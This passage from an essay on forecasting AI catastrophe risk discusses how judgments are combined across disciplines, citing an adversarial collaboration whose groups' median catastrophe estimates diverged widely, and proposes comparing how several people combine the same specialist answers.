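Dividing the question among disciplines works much less well for what happens after powerful AI arrives. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration gave almost the same probability of very capable AI by 2100, but their final median probabilities of a catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. A combiner who took the first probability from machine learning researchers would still have to judge for herself nearly everything that separates those two medians. That judgment is broad, and it is hard to check because much of it is about how far to trust a long argument that nobody can test. She gets no more feedback on that than anyone else.

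Giving five people the same sheet of specialists' answers would help show how much the total depends on who combines them. Each person would write down the conditional probabilities that connect the answers before working out a total, so readers could compare their reasoning line by line. If all five totals fell between 3% and 6%, the specialists' answers would mostly determine the result, unless the five agreed because they had all learned from the same books. If the totals ran from 0.1% to 20%, readers would know that the differences came from the people combining the answers, and could see at which line their reasoning diverged.

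A government that reads the international report and then sets a budget for AI safety has combined the separate answers, probably quickly and without writing down how. This would still happen if a committee stopped at the separate answers, as an outsider who finds combining them too subjective might prefer.
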